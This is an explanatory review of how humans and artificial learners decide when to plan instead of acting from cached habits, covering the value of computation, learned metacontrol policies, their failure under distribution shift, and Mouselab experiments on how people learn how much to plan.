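# Learned policies for when to plan, and how they fail in unfamiliar environments

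## Planning, stored habits and the choice between them

People, animals and artificial agents choose their actions in two broad ways. They can repeat what has worked before, which is quick, or work out where each option would lead and pick the best one, which takes time and attention. Psychologists call these habitual and goal-directed behaviour, and engineers build both into machines. A learner that can do both also needs a way to decide which to use, and experience shapes that decision too. Someone who repeatedly finds that thinking about a task makes no difference will eventually stop thinking about it. This is usually sensible, but if the world then changes, the old action and the judgement that thinking makes no difference may both be wrong.

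A commuter has driven to work over the same bridge for years. One morning the bridge is shut, or her firm has moved to the other side of town. She could find a better route with a minute or two of thought, but on autopilot she drives to the bridge or to the old office. Drummond and Niv (2020), in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, describe a similar case in which people who have moved house can plan a new route home, but may take the turn to their old address while talking to a friend or listening to the radio.

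### Stored values and planning

The terms used here come from reinforcement learning, the study of how to learn from reward by trial and error. A *state* is the situation the learner is in, such as the junction near the commuter's home. An *action* is something she can do there, such as turning left for the bridge or right for the ring road. A *reward* is a number that scores the result, which for a commuter could be minus the minutes spent driving. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each state. The *value* of an action is the total reward she can expect if she takes it and continues from there, usually with later rewards counted a little less.

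One way to obtain these values is to learn them directly from experience and store them. A *cache* is a stored value or a stored policy that the learner uses without working out consequences afresh. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, set out the usual rule for learning cached values. After each action the learner computes a prediction error:

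δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here Q(s, a) is the stored value of action a in state s, r is the reward that followed, and γ max Q(s′, a′) is the stored value of the best action in the next state, discounted for delay. The stored value is then updated to Q(s, a) + αδ, where α is a learning rate between 0 and 1, which moves it part of the way towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′).

Suppose the bridge route takes 20 minutes and the ring road 35, and treat the whole drive as one action, so that no next state enters the sum. After years of commuting, the cached values are −20 and −35. Then the bridge closes, and driving up to the barrier, turning back and going round takes 55 minutes. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first such morning changes the bridge's value from −20 to −23.5, which is still higher than −35. A commuter who acted on cached values alone would drive to the closed bridge on six mornings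 before the ring road had the higher value. The closure has made her once-accurate cache wrong, or *stale*.

Hearing about the closure on the radio would not spare her those mornings. As Drummond and Niv explain, a cached value combines all the reward that an action has tended to bring, without recording where each part came from. She therefore cannot tell how much of the −20 depended on the bridge. A cached value also stays the same when her goal changes, because it is not linked to any particular outcome and so does not adjust when an outcome loses its worth. Daw, Niv and Dayan made this point in 2005 in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*.

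*Planning* means working out an action's consequences with a model of the environment before acting. The commuter's model is a mental map of which road leads where, how long each stretch takes and where the office is. Once she removes the bridge from this map, her next plan uses the ring road, on the very first morning. But planning takes time, and searching through many possible futures is prone to error. According to Daw and colleagues, the inaccuracies build up with each step of the search. A well-practised cache can therefore be both faster and more accurate than planning.

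Much of the evidence that animals switch between planning and habit comes from rats. In the experiments that Daw and colleagues review, hungry rats learned to press a lever for food. The experimenters then made the food less appealing, by feeding the rats beforehand or by pairing the food with illness, and counted lever presses in a test without food, so that the rats could not learn anything new from receiving it. After moderate training, the rats pressed much less. After extensive training, they kept pressing for food they no longer wanted. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region involved in habits, still responded to the change in the food's appeal, however long they had trained. Long practice therefore seems to leave rats able to plan but stop them from doing so. Rats can even switch between planning and habit within a single sequence of actions. Drummond and Niv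 describe rats that had learned, while hungry, to press a lever and then pull a chain for food. Once full, they kept pressing the lever but pulled the chain far less.

### A new goal, a new layout, a new cost of thinking

Moving the office changes only the commuter's goal, while closing the bridge changes only the road layout. A commuter who relies wholly on cached values will drive the wrong way after either change, and a perfect planner will cope with both. The distinction matters because learners can also store something between cached values and a full map.

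The *successor representation* is a stored record of how often each later place tends to be reached from the current one. Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026), in *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, illustrate it with a person who usually drives home from work but sometimes takes the subway to a bar. The record for "workplace" contains how often that person expects to reach the car, the subway, home and the bar. If the bar becomes more attractive, the person can correct their choice immediately by combining the record with the new reward. But the record itself becomes outdated if the subway stops running to the bar, and the person can update it only by making new trips from work.

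Musial and colleagues tested people on both kinds of change. Participants looked for hidden cash in a virtual apartment and learned which of four paths paid best. They then experienced a change on trials that began partway along the paths. Finally, they chose again from the start, which required them to connect the change to a decision several steps earlier. The 130 low-risk drinkers who did this version of the task adapted well when the rewards moved. When the connections between places changed, they switched paths no more often than in a control condition where the best path stayed the same.

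A planner who is slow to learn new connections could produce a similar pattern. Musial and colleagues think a form of successor representation is more likely, partly because people answered faster after a layout change than after a reward change, even though the layout change would have given a planner more to work out. They had to modify the standard version after the fact to fit the rest of the data, so the exact mechanism remains open. Either way, adapting at once to a moved office does not show that a commuter plans, and she may still drive to the closed bridge.

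The amount of reward a learner gives up by planning can also change, even when the goal and layout stay the same. Keramati and colleagues calculate this loss as the time that planning takes, multiplied by the average reward the learner earns per unit of time. Suppose the commuter begins to take a talkative child to school, and a route she could once think through in two minutes now takes ten. Some years later the child has left home, and she can plan quickly again. The cached values of her routes may have been right throughout, but her judgment of whether planning is worth the time can become outdated.

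Any of these changes can cause a *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations a learner trained on and those it now meets. The risk is clearest for a *reactive policy*, a network that maps the current observation straight to an action without search. *When to Plan* (Labiosa and Hanna, 2026) models such a policy as near-optimal on the states in its training set and possibly far worse on all others. A learner *misgeneralizes* when it applies what it learned in training to new situations and fails as a result.

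Unfamiliar situations and stale cached values often occur together, but either can occur without the other. Fog makes the drive unfamiliar, but the old route is still the best one. If a bridge closes overnight, the cached value at the junction near home is stale even though the junction looks exactly as it did yesterday.

### A learned rule for when to plan

The *metacontrol policy* is the rule for deciding whether, and how much, to plan before acting. Ideally, it would weigh how much thinking will improve the choice against the time and effort required. Researchers call this net benefit the value of computation. Boureau, Sokol-Hessner and Daw point out in *Deciding How To Decide* that calculating it exactly would lead to an infinite regress, because the learner would have to deliberate about whether to deliberate. They suggest that the brain instead uses rough running estimates. The average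 rate of reward can indicate how much reward is lost by taking time to deliberate, and the degree to which one's actions affect the outcome can indicate the benefit of choosing carefully.

Kool, Cushman and Gershman propose in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* that the brain learns a value for each way of deciding, much as it learns values for actions, and bases it on the rewards that followed and the effort required. Learning a metacontrol policy by trial and error, from rewards and the effort of thinking, is called *metacognitive reinforcement learning*.

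Some support for this idea comes from two versions of a laboratory game. In the newer version, people who planned more earned more, with a correlation of 0.55. In the older version, neither simulations nor data showed a reliable link. Kool and colleagues report that when a trial was worth five times the usual amount, players planned more in the newer version but not in the older one. If players simply thought harder whenever more money was at stake, they would have planned more in both. They had apparently learned whether planning increased their earnings in the version they were playing.

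A learned rule for when to plan can become outdated. In the model that Keramati and colleagues built, the learner plans when its cached values are uncertain enough that better information might change its choice. They acknowledge that verbal instructions can change the information available to the planning system without changing the cached values, and so without changing the signal that triggers planning. A commuter who has crossed the same bridge for years would have very little uncertainty, so a traffic bulletin on the radio would correct her knowledge of the roads without prompting her to use it. This is a property of one model, and real drivers do act on traffic news, so experiments are needed to show how often the failure occurs.

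Artificial agents face a similar difficulty. Labiosa and Hanna note that a metacontrol policy given the raw state of the environment would face the same distribution shift as the reactive policy. They instead give their own metacontrol policy a measure of the reactive policy's uncertainty.

### When a learner plans too little

To test whether learners of this kind plan too little after a change, we need a precise definition. A learner underestimates planning if planning would be worthwhile and the learner is able to plan, but its learned policy still does not select planning.

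All of these conditions must hold at once, and in many apparent cases at least one does not. If the commuter has not heard about the closure, she would still choose the bridge after planning, so planning would not help. If she is new in town and doesn't know the roads, she lacks the means to plan. If she stops to plan but plans badly, her metacontrol policy worked and the fault lies elsewhere. The same is true of a learner that plans competently towards the wrong goal, a failure that researchers call goal misgeneralization. An experimenter can test whether a learner is able to plan and would benefit from it by making it plan, then checking whether it does better after accounting for the time spent planning. To test whether its learned policy calls for planning, the experimenter must let the learner choose.

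In commuters' behaviour, planning too little is easily confused with experimenting too little. In February 2014 a strike closed 171 of the London Underground's 270 stations for at least part of two days. *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation* (Larcom, Rauch and Willems, 2015) followed individual travellers through their electronic tickets and found that some kept the routes the strike had pushed them into, presumably because they preferred them. Travellers who planned with the Underground map might well have chosen their old routes, because the map distorts distances badly, and the strike's effect was stronger where the distortion was worse. The paper concludes that people experiment too little in normal times.

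In the reverse case, an outdated stored habit can persist in someone who already acts differently. Walker, Thomas and Verplanken (2015), in *Old habits die hard*, surveyed workers at a charity in Britain before it moved its headquarters to another town, and again one and four weeks afterwards. Among those who had changed how they travelled, the old habit weakened immediately but took weeks to fade, while a new one developed alongside it. Finding an outdated habit therefore does not show that the person has failed to plan.

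Planning too much deserves equal attention. Labiosa and Hanna built their agent partly because one that always plans loses time on ground where its reactive policy would have done just as well. Reversing the earlier test, a learner plans too much when its learned policy calls for planning even though its cache is good enough to act on and planning would take more time than it saves. A commuter who has lived through a year of closures may go on checking the roads every morning long after the bridge has reopened. If the check takes two minutes and spares her a 20-minute detour on one morning in a hundred, she spends two minutes a day to save an average of 12 seconds. The habit would save time overall only if the bridge were closed more than one morning in ten.

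## What planning is worth and what a learner stores instead

The commuter can tell whether a two-minute check is worthwhile because she knows how often the bridge closes and how long the detour takes. Most decisions about whether to think are harder. She may not know how much she will learn from a few minutes with a map, and what she learns in the first minute affects whether a second is worthwhile. Researchers therefore treat whether to keep thinking as a separate decision problem.

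### Thinking as a decision problem

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, trace the idea to 1968, when J. E. Matheson and I. J. Good independently proposed choosing computations by how much they should improve a decision. Between 1988 and 1991 Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed it into a problem with a sequence of choices. In this *meta-level decision problem*, a state is a set of beliefs, such as the commuter's estimates of how long each route takes. An action is either one computation, such as imagining a single route, or "stop". Each computation changes the beliefs and costs an amount λ. Stopping earns the expected value of whichever real action then looks best. A learner who performs N computations before stopping therefore expects to earn

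E[value of the best-looking action at the end − λN]

The same scheme fits a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. In *Re-FORC* (2025), the state is the question plus the reasoning so far. The model can reason for another block of tokens (word fragments), stop and answer, or switch to a different model.

In these terms, the value of computation is

VOC(c, b) = E[U(b′)] − U(b) − E[total cost]

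Here b is the learner's current beliefs and U(b) is the expected value of the action that looks best under them. The learner performs computation c, continues as well as possible, and ends with beliefs b′. The total cost covers c and everything that follows it. *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 2013) gives the resulting rule, which is to keep performing the computation with the highest net value until none has a positive net value, then take the action that looks best.

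As Sezener (2018), in *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning*, points out, a computation is valuable only if it can alter what the learner does. This shows in Russell's formula for the benefit of examining an alternative to the current favourite:

benefit = ∫ p(x)(x − α) dx, for x from α upwards

The favourite is worth α, and p(x) is the probability density of the alternative's estimated value after the computation. Estimates below α add nothing, because the learner would keep the favourite anyway.

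Suppose the bridge route takes 20 minutes and the commuter has never tried a certain back road. She thinks it takes either 16 or 32 minutes, with both equally likely. The average is 24, so without further thought she takes the bridge. She could find out which time is right by studying the map for a minute. Half the time this would save her 4 minutes, and otherwise she would still take the bridge, so the expected benefit is 2 minutes and the value of computation is 2 − 1 = 1 minute. If the back road could take only 22 or 26 minutes, the average would still be 24, but studying the map would waste a minute because the bridge would be faster either way.

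Hay and colleagues also prove that an optimal learner's expected number of computations is at most the benefit of knowing everything divided by the penalty for one computation. This limit applies only to the average. If the evidence keeps coming out even, the next computation is as useful as the first, regardless of the penalties already incurred. They construct a case in which an optimal learner can continue for any length of time, until the total penalty exceeds what the decision is worth.

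### Why exact calculation does not pay

To calculate the value of a computation exactly, a learner has to look ahead to all the computations that might follow. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) describes a case where the shortcut of treating each computation as the last goes wrong. An emergency manager must use slow weather simulations to decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado. She loses 1 point for each city she evacuates and 20 points for each badly hit city she fails to evacuate. At the start, she gives each city a 10% chance of serious damage.

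Leaving a city alone therefore has an expected loss of 2 points, so she would evacuate. One reassuring simulation would lower the chance of damage to 5% and the expected loss to 1 point, the same as evacuating, so a single simulation cannot improve her decision. Two reassuring simulations, which she has about an 86% chance of getting, would lower the expected loss to 0.67 points, a third of a point less than evacuating. But a manager who values each simulation as if it were her last sees no benefit in running the first.

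According to Hay and colleagues, this shortcut often stops computing too early but never continues when the optimal policy would stop. A learner that uses it may therefore plan too little even in a world that never changes.

The shortcut can still be useful. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, call the assumption behind it "untenable in general", yet their program for the board game Othello beat a standard search program while examining far fewer positions. A refined version that Russell tested won six of eight games against a standard search to depth six while examining about one-sixtieth as many positions, though eight games is a small sample.

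Looking further ahead removes the bias but soon takes too much computation. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) explains that the value of exploring one branch of a plan depends on whether the learner will go on to explore the others, so branches cannot be valued separately. Callaway and colleagues used tree-shaped planning problems in which each location hides a gain or loss of one point. The learner either doesn't know a location's value or knows that it is good or bad, so a tree of 15 locations has about 14 million possible belief states. The next size up, with 31 locations, has more than 600 trillion. Callaway and colleagues computed the optimal policy for the smaller tree but gave up on larger ones because each would have taken much longer than six hours.

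In *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, Lin (2015) proves that deciding optimally when to plan is at most polynomially harder than planning itself, so the extra work does not grow exponentially. But an agent would still spend more effort deciding whether to plan than planning, and it would run into the regress that Boureau and colleagues described. To predict what planning will achieve, the agent may also have to run its planner to the end, which leaves it nothing to decide. In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2003) also derive hardness results for three settings that they expect most real systems to face.

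### A weighted sum fitted to practice

Callaway and colleagues avoid the calculation by learning an approximation. If more thinking never makes decisions worse on average, the benefit of thinking on must lie between the benefit of deciding after one more computation and the benefit of knowing everything. Both are much easier to compute than the exact value. The learner estimates the value of a computation as

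w₁ × (benefit of one more computation) + w₂ × (benefit of knowing everything) + w₃ × (benefit of knowing everything relevant to this computation) − w₄ × (cost of the computation)

The first three weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The fourth is at least 1, and can be higher to account for later computations the learner may need to do before the current one is useful.

To find the weights, the program tries one set on a batch of practice problems and records the average reward minus a penalty for thinking. It uses the results so far to choose the next set to try, and keeps a set that did well. The learner stores only these weights and recalculates the benefits from its current beliefs for each new decision.

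Callaway and colleagues first tested the method on a yes-or-no prediction. The learner gained a point for a correct answer, lost a point for a wrong one, and could trade points for up to 29 pieces of evidence before answering. The learned policy scored at most 5.19% below the optimum, and on average 20.3% above the shortcut that treats each computation as the last.

The second test was a choice among two to five options of unknown quality. The learned policy scored 0.6535, or 99.1% of the optimal 0.6596. The shortcut scored 0.60, and a policy that always computed for as long as possible scored only 0.20. A general-purpose deep network scored 0.58, despite far more training.

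In the tree-shaped planning problems, the learned policy reached 98.4% of the optimum on the two sizes where the optimum was available. Across all sizes, it earned 0.392 points per step, compared with 0.307 for the shortcut. Always planning in full lost 1.74 points per step, because looking everywhere used up far more points than the better route earned.

The tornado scenario tested whether the method still helped when its own computing time was counted. Choosing which simulation to run took a few thousandths of a second, while running one took between 15 minutes and 16 hours. The learned policy led to better evacuation decisions than splitting the simulations evenly between cities. Callaway and colleagues fitted one set of weights to a problem with 20 cities and 50 simulations, then reused it for 10 and 30 cities and for other numbers of simulations, so stored weights can still work after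 some changes to the problem.

He, Jain and Lieder (*Have I done enough planning or should I plan more?*, 2022) fit a weighted sum of 52 features to people's choices. Zhao, Tian and colleagues (*ROI-Reasoning*, 2026) train language models to predict how much reasoning a problem will need and whether the problem is worth attempting.

The near-optimal scores come from test problems of the same kind as the practice problems, with the same cost of thinking. This matters because the best weights can change with that cost. For the yes-or-no task, Callaway and colleagues calculated the exact value of computation and looked for the weights that best reproduced it. When a computation cost 0.1 points, the best fit was the benefit of one more computation minus its cost, but at 0.001 points, most of the weight moved to the benefit of knowing everything.

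Suppose a learner keeps the first set of weights after the penalty for thinking falls. It starts with no idea of the answer and gathers one piece of evidence, which favours "yes". A second piece could at most make the two answers equally likely again, so it cannot improve the decision on its own. The old weights give it a value of 0 − 0.001, and the learner stops. The weights fitted to the lower penalty give about +0.12, and a learner using them would continue. The commuter whose talkative child has left home is in a similar position if she still judges planning by how hard it was during the school run.

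### The direction of the error

The effect of a less reliable cache is easiest to see in a learner that stores a single number for the value of planning. Suppose its cached action is wrong on 5% of training trials. Planning always finds the right action, which is worth 4 points more than the wrong one, and costs 1 point. On average, planning is worth

0.05 × 4 − 1 = −0.8

The learner is right to skip it. Then the environment changes and the cached action is wrong on 60% of trials. Planning is now worth

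0.60 × 4 − 1 = +1.4

but the stored estimate is still −0.8. The learner goes on acting from its cache and gives up an average of 1.4 points per trial. Since it no longer plans, it also gets little of the evidence that would correct the estimate.

More generally, let p be the share of trials on which the cache is wrong, G the gain from correcting it and λ the cost of planning. Planning is worth pG − λ. If only p changes, the error in the stored estimate is

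(p_old G − λ) − (p_new G − λ) = (p_old − p_new) G

The error is negative when the cache was more reliable in training than it is now, so a learner trained in stable conditions undervalues planning in less stable ones. In the example, the error is (0.05 − 0.60) × 4 = −2.2. Training in changeable conditions has the opposite effect. A learner trained where the cache was wrong on 60% of trials stores a value of +1.4 for planning. If it moves somewhere the cache is wrong on only 5% of trials, it keeps planning and loses 0.8 points per trial.

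A wrong estimate leads to a wrong decision only when the change crosses the point where planning breaks even, p = λ/G, which is 25% here. If the cache goes from being wrong on 5% of trials to being wrong on 20%, the stored estimate is too low, but planning is still not worthwhile. The same logic applies to the other two quantities. If the stakes rise or thinking takes less effort after training, the old estimate is too low.

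A single number also works badly for a learner trained in both kinds of conditions. If half its training trials were stable and half changeable, the cache was wrong on 32.5% of them, and the stored value of planning is +0.3. The learner therefore plans on every trial, including the stable ones, where planning loses 0.8 points. If a feature such as roadwork signs distinguished the two conditions, the learner could store a separate estimate for each and plan only in changeable conditions. This would raise its average gain from planning from 0.3 to 0.7 points per trial.

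The method of Callaway and colleagues can adjust faster than a stored average, because it recalculates the benefits of thinking from current beliefs. Once the learner believes that its cache is wrong on 60% of trials, the benefit of knowing everything rises from 0.2 to 2.4 points with the same weights. But if it still believes the figure is 5%, no permitted set of weights will make it plan. None of the three benefits can then exceed 0.2, their weights add up to 1, and the weight on the cost is at least 1, so the estimate is at most 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Retraining the weights would not help this learner until it notices that the world has changed.

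Research on a related problem, choosing an algorithm for numerical optimization, suggests that learned policies of this kind can fail after a shift. *Reinforcement learning to choose optimizers* (2026) describes an evaluation by Ma and colleagues in which several learned methods failed on problems from outside their training distribution, while classical algorithms remained robust. It also describes a learned selector that did not transfer from one standard collection of test problems to another, which its developers attributed to the low similarity between the two. These failures are evidence of poor transfer, but they don't show whether a learned policy for when to plan would err towards planning too little, because choosing the wrong algorithm is a different kind of error.

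### When the model is wrong too

The calculation so far assumes that planning always finds the right action, but a change that makes the cache stale can also make the learner's model of the environment wrong. If the city closes the bridge and reverses several one-way streets on the same night, the commuter may use her old mental map to plan a route down a road she can no longer use.

Suppose planning corrects a share q of the wrong cached choices but spoils a share r of the right ones, and each choice is still worth 4 points. Planning is then worth

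p q G − (1 − p) r G − λ

In the changed environment, the cache is wrong on 60% of trials. If planning corrects half of the wrong choices and spoils a quarter of the right ones, its value is 1.2 − 0.4 − 1 = −0.2. Planning still reduces the error rate from 60% to 40%, but this no longer offsets the penalty of 1 for planning. If planning with a worse model corrects a fifth of the wrong choices and spoils half of the right ones, the error rate rises to 68%, and following the cache would be better even without the penalty.

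In both cases the stored estimate of −0.8 leads to the right decision by luck. The learner is therefore not planning too little, even though its cached action is wrong on most trials.

How much harm a wrong model does depends on how planning uses it. In *Leveraging Machine Learning to Automatically Derive Robust Planning Strategies from Biased Models*, Kemtur, Jain and colleagues (2020) tested Callaway's method on a route-planning game, using wrong descriptions of the environment. Each location on the map hid a gain or a loss, and the learner could give up one point to reveal it before choosing a path. Some locations had much larger possible gains and losses than others, so a good strategy was to reveal those first. The wrong descriptions simulated memory errors, such as recalling the whole map as if it resembled the last row.

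The method earned an average of 42.47 points when it took these descriptions at face value, and 53.25 when it also considered which real environments could have produced the description and updated its view as it looked around. Without this correction, fitting the method to a false description taught the learner a strategy suited to the described environment, so it looked in the wrong places and missed the locations with the highest stakes.

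Even so, planning with the wrong description was far better than not planning, since gains and losses in the game balance and a random path would earn about zero. One reason is that each look revealed a location's true reward, even when the description was wrong about it. A commuter who plans entirely from memory can't correct her mistakes this way until she is on the road. The game also had no cached route to fall back on, so it could not show when a stale cache would beat a faulty plan. Kemtur and colleagues also gave the corrected version the same rules for memory errors that they had used to distort the descriptions, an advantage few real learners have.

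## How people learn how much to plan

Callaway and colleagues' program tuned its weights on practice problems and kept those that scored highest after a penalty for thinking. People may learn when to plan in a similar way, by noticing whether planning has paid off. This is hard to test because nobody can observe planning directly. A commuter who pauses for ten seconds may be comparing three routes or thinking about lunch, and many different ways of planning can lead to the same turn.

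### A maze that records planning

The Mouselab task makes planning visible by charging people to look ahead. *A computational process-tracing method for measuring people's planning strategies* (Jain, Callaway and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard version, in which the player moves a spider three steps outwards from the centre of a web. The spider can go left, up or right on the first step, must continue in the same direction on the second, and turns left or right on the third. This gives six routes through twelve locations, and each location hides a gain or a loss.

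Before moving, the player can click on any location to reveal the amount hidden there. In the standard version, each click deducts one point. To collect the amount, the player has to steer the spider there with the arrow keys. Players can click as often as they like or not at all, and their score is the total along their route minus the deductions. The next trial has new hidden amounts.

Each click stands for one step of planning, in which a person imagines a future situation and judges how good it would be. In the meta-level decision problem, the amounts revealed so far determine the player's beliefs, a click is a computation, the fee is λ, and moving the spider means "stop". The record of clicks shows how much a person planned, in what order, and when they stopped. Jain and colleagues used such records to catalogue 79 planning strategies, which range from moving without clicking to inspecting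 the end points first and working backwards.

### Planning more where it pays

He and colleagues used the task to vary how much planning was worth. They randomly assigned 208 people to four versions of the game, and each person played 35 trials of one version. In two versions, the locations held between −1,000 and +100 points. In the other two, they held between −6 and +6. Within each pair, one version charged 5 points per click and the other charged 1. Players earned 0.2 cents per point and received only minimal instructions, so they had to learn from experience how much planning was worth.

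When the amounts are small, a click can raise the expected value of the best-looking route by at most 2 points. Half the time, the click shows that a route is worse than expected and the player can choose another, and half the time it adds 4 points on average. A player who knows this should never click when the fee is 5, but gains a point on average from the first click when the fee is 1. When the amounts are large, the first click is worth 160 points, so neither fee matters much.

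| Hidden amounts | Fee per click | Average clicks per trial | Average trend | Players who clicked significantly more over time | Players who clicked significantly less over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 5 | 5.58 | Rising | 16 of 50 | 11 of 50 |
| Large | 1 | 5.69 | Rising | 26 of 46 | 6 of 46 |
| Small | 5 | 0.64 | Falling | 0 of 47 | 27 of 47 |
| Small | 1 | 2.59 | Falling | 8 of 50 | 9 of 50 |

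Over time, people on average planned more where planning paid well and less where it paid little. The fee had a detectable effect only when the amounts were small.

Individuals varied more than these averages suggest. Of the 96 players with large amounts, 42 clicked significantly more as the game went on, but 17 clicked significantly less, even though a click was worth far more than its fee. He and colleagues also excluded 15 people who never clicked, including 8 with large amounts who therefore could not have learned from experience that clicking was useless.

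In *What are the mechanisms underlying metacognitive learning in the context of planning?*, He and Lieder (2023) report that players with small amounts also ended up planning less than the best strategy would. Since clicking is never worthwhile at a fee of 5, the shortfall must come from players who paid a fee of 1. He and Lieder suggest that planning had another downside for these players that the models did not include. If that downside was mental effort, the players may have planned the right amount after all.

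People's planning can improve quickly. In *Learning planning strategies without feedback*, Srinivas, He and Lieder (2023) ran a version of the task in which the largest amounts lay at the ends of the routes. Players who saw their score after each of 30 trials planned much better within about nine trials, then improved slowly. A second group played 120 trials but saw their score on only a quarter of them. This group improved rapidly for about 13 trials, at a rate not significantly different from the first group's, and eventually reached a similar level.

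Players could learn without seeing a score because their clicks had already shown them roughly what their route was worth. Models in which people grade their own plans best explained 83% of the players who rarely saw a score. After the early burst of learning, however, players improved only through trials that showed them a score.

### When results hide the benefit of planning

The theory that people learn how far to plan by reinforcement comes from Krueger, Lieder and Griffiths (2017), in *Enhancing metacognitive reinforcement learning using reward structures and feedback*, who built on earlier work about choosing between strategies. In their model, the learner chooses how many steps to look ahead, h, and learns from the money the plan earns minus the cost of making it:

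cost = λ × bʰ × h

Here b is the number of options at each step. With two options, the penalty is 2λ for looking one step ahead and 64λ for looking four steps ahead. The model predicts that people will learn faster when they can clearly tell from their results whether planning helped.

Krueger and colleagues tested this with 304 people who planned chains of flights between six cities. The screen showed how much money each flight would gain or lose. People in one group made money if they planned all the way to the end and lost money if they planned any less. For the other group, the researchers shifted all the amounts in each problem up or down. In half the problems even a perfect planner lost at least $10, and in the other half even the most short-sighted planner gained at least $10.

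Every route in a problem had the same number of flights, so the shift did not change the gap between good and bad routes, and both groups stood to gain equally from planning. Yet with four flights to go, the second group looked an average of 2.65 steps ahead, compared with 2.96 in the first, and its results did not improve significantly with practice.

People can therefore plan too little even when their environment hasn't changed, if random variation in outcomes obscures the benefit of planning. A commuter whose journey varies by half an hour with the traffic would find it hard to notice that checking the map saves her four minutes.

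In a second experiment, Krueger and colleagues made short-sightedness costly straight away. Players who did not look far enough ahead had to wait before the next problem, for

7 × (2^(l − h) − 1) seconds

where l is the number of flights and h is how far ahead the player seemed to have looked. With three flights, looking one step ahead meant a wait of 21 seconds, looking two steps ahead meant 7 seconds, and a full plan meant no wait. A control group waited 8 seconds regardless. Of the 324 participants, those with the informative delays improved during training and the control group did not. In four final trials without delays, the trained group's advantage fell just short of significance (a one-sided p of 0.063). The experiment therefore leaves open whether people had learned that planning was worthwhile or only that it spared them a wait.

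### Three accounts of what people learn

Researchers have since proposed several ways in which people might learn from such results. The three main accounts differ in what the learner stores.

**Choosing among whole strategies.** This account treats strategies like slot machines with unknown payouts, which mathematicians call a bandit problem. The learner has a repertoire of complete strategies, such as "inspect end points until one is good", and estimates the average score that each one earns. Jain, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *How do people learn how to plan?*, gave their model 38 strategies. In its simplest form, the Bayesian update after each trial is

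m ← m + [v / (v + s²)] × (score − m)

where m is the estimated average for the strategy just used, v is the learner's uncertainty about that average, and s² is how much scores vary from trial to trial. To choose its next strategy, the learner draws a random value for each one from the range it considers plausible, then uses the strategy with the highest draw. A little-known strategy has a wide range, so it sometimes wins and gets another try. As v shrinks with practice, each new score moves the estimate less, which would make a well-practised learner slow to correct its estimate after a change.

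**Learning the value of each computation.** Here the learner estimates how much each possible click is worth, given what it has already seen. (This "learned value of computation" is separate from the learned value of control, a theory about mental effort that shares its abbreviation.) The estimate is a weighted sum of features:

Q(b, c) ≈ w₁f₁(b, c) + w₂f₂(b, c) + … 

The features include how uncertain a location's value is, whether it lies on the most promising route, and whether the player has already found a good enough route. After each click, the learner adjusts the weights so that its estimates better match

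r + Q(b′, c′)

where r is the immediate reward, which for a click is minus the fee, and Q(b′, c′) is the estimated value of the next click or of stopping. Suppose a click costs 1 point and the learner expects 6 points from what it does next. The click was then worth 5. If the learner had predicted 3, it will value similar clicks more highly in future. This is the same kind of learning that produces cached action values, applied to steps of thought.

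**Adjusting the strategy directly.** The third account uses REINFORCE, a standard algorithm of a kind known as *policy gradient*. The learner again has weights on features, but the weights set the probability of each click and of stopping. After each trial, the weights change by

w ← w + α Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ rₜ ∇ ln π(cₜ | bₜ)

The sum covers every click in the trial and the decision to stop. π(cₜ | bₜ) is the probability that the learner would make choice cₜ given what it had seen, and ∇ is the change in the weights that would most increase the logarithm of that probability. rₜ is the reward credited to the choice, α is the learning rate, and γ discounts later steps. The update makes a choice more likely if it is credited with a gain and less likely if it is credited with a loss.

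A player pays for each click at once but sees the payoff only after moving, so it is hard to tell which clicks helped. He and colleagues therefore tested versions in which the learner also rewards itself for useful information. After each click, the learner uses the new information to estimate the value of the route that now looks best and the value of the route it would have taken before the click. The *pseudo-reward* is the first value minus the second.

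Suppose a player intends to go left and every route has an expected value of zero. A click reveals a loss of 48 on the left route. The old plan is now worth −48 and any other route is worth 0, so the pseudo-reward is 48. If the click had revealed a gain of 48 instead, the pseudo-reward would have been zero, because the player already planned to go left. Players can therefore learn to plan more from finding a loss, provided they find it in time to change their route.

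None of these learners stores the reason planning helped. If the fee dropped from 5 points to 1, the bandit learner's estimates would stay the same until new trials corrected them. The other two can respond to what a click reveals, but they get no such information once they stop clicking.

### No single winner

Researchers compare the accounts by fitting each model to each person's behaviour and seeing which fits best, usually with a penalty for extra parameters. The best-fitting model differs from study to study.

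Jain and colleagues compared models using data from 39 people who played 31 trials. The bandit model best predicted the scores of about 15 people, a model with no learning those of 10, the value-of-computation model those of 9 and REINFORCE those of 4. But the bandit model switched from a poor strategy to a good one in 2.6 trials on average, while people took about 7.5. The value-of-computation model improved more gradually, as people did, but it kept planning after people would have stopped. It found the best strategy in 12% of cases, compared with 54% for people. Adding a separate rule for when to stop planning brought it closer to human behaviour.

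In the experiment on the amount of planning, He and colleagues found the reverse. Versions of REINFORCE best described 137 of 193 people, and value-of-computation models best described the other 56. The most successful single model, REINFORCE with pseudo-rewards, was best for only 44 people. Overall, models with and without pseudo-rewards did about equally well.

The fitted learning rates may explain why some people adapted badly. With small amounts and a fee of 1, players whose clicking rose had an average learning rate of 0.025, compared with 0.006 for those whose clicking fell. He et al. suggest that the first group overreacted to recent results and swung between too much planning and too little. However, that group had only eight players, and the difference in learning rates was barely significant.

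In *Measuring and modelling how people learn how to plan*, the same team also varied where people should look when planning. Depending on the version, the largest amounts were near the start, at the ends or spread evenly throughout, and 174 people gradually adopted strategies that suited their version. REINFORCE and the value-of-computation model each described 71 people best, although REINFORCE had the better average fit. The team traced poor adaptation to a failure to learn at all and a reluctance to try alternatives.

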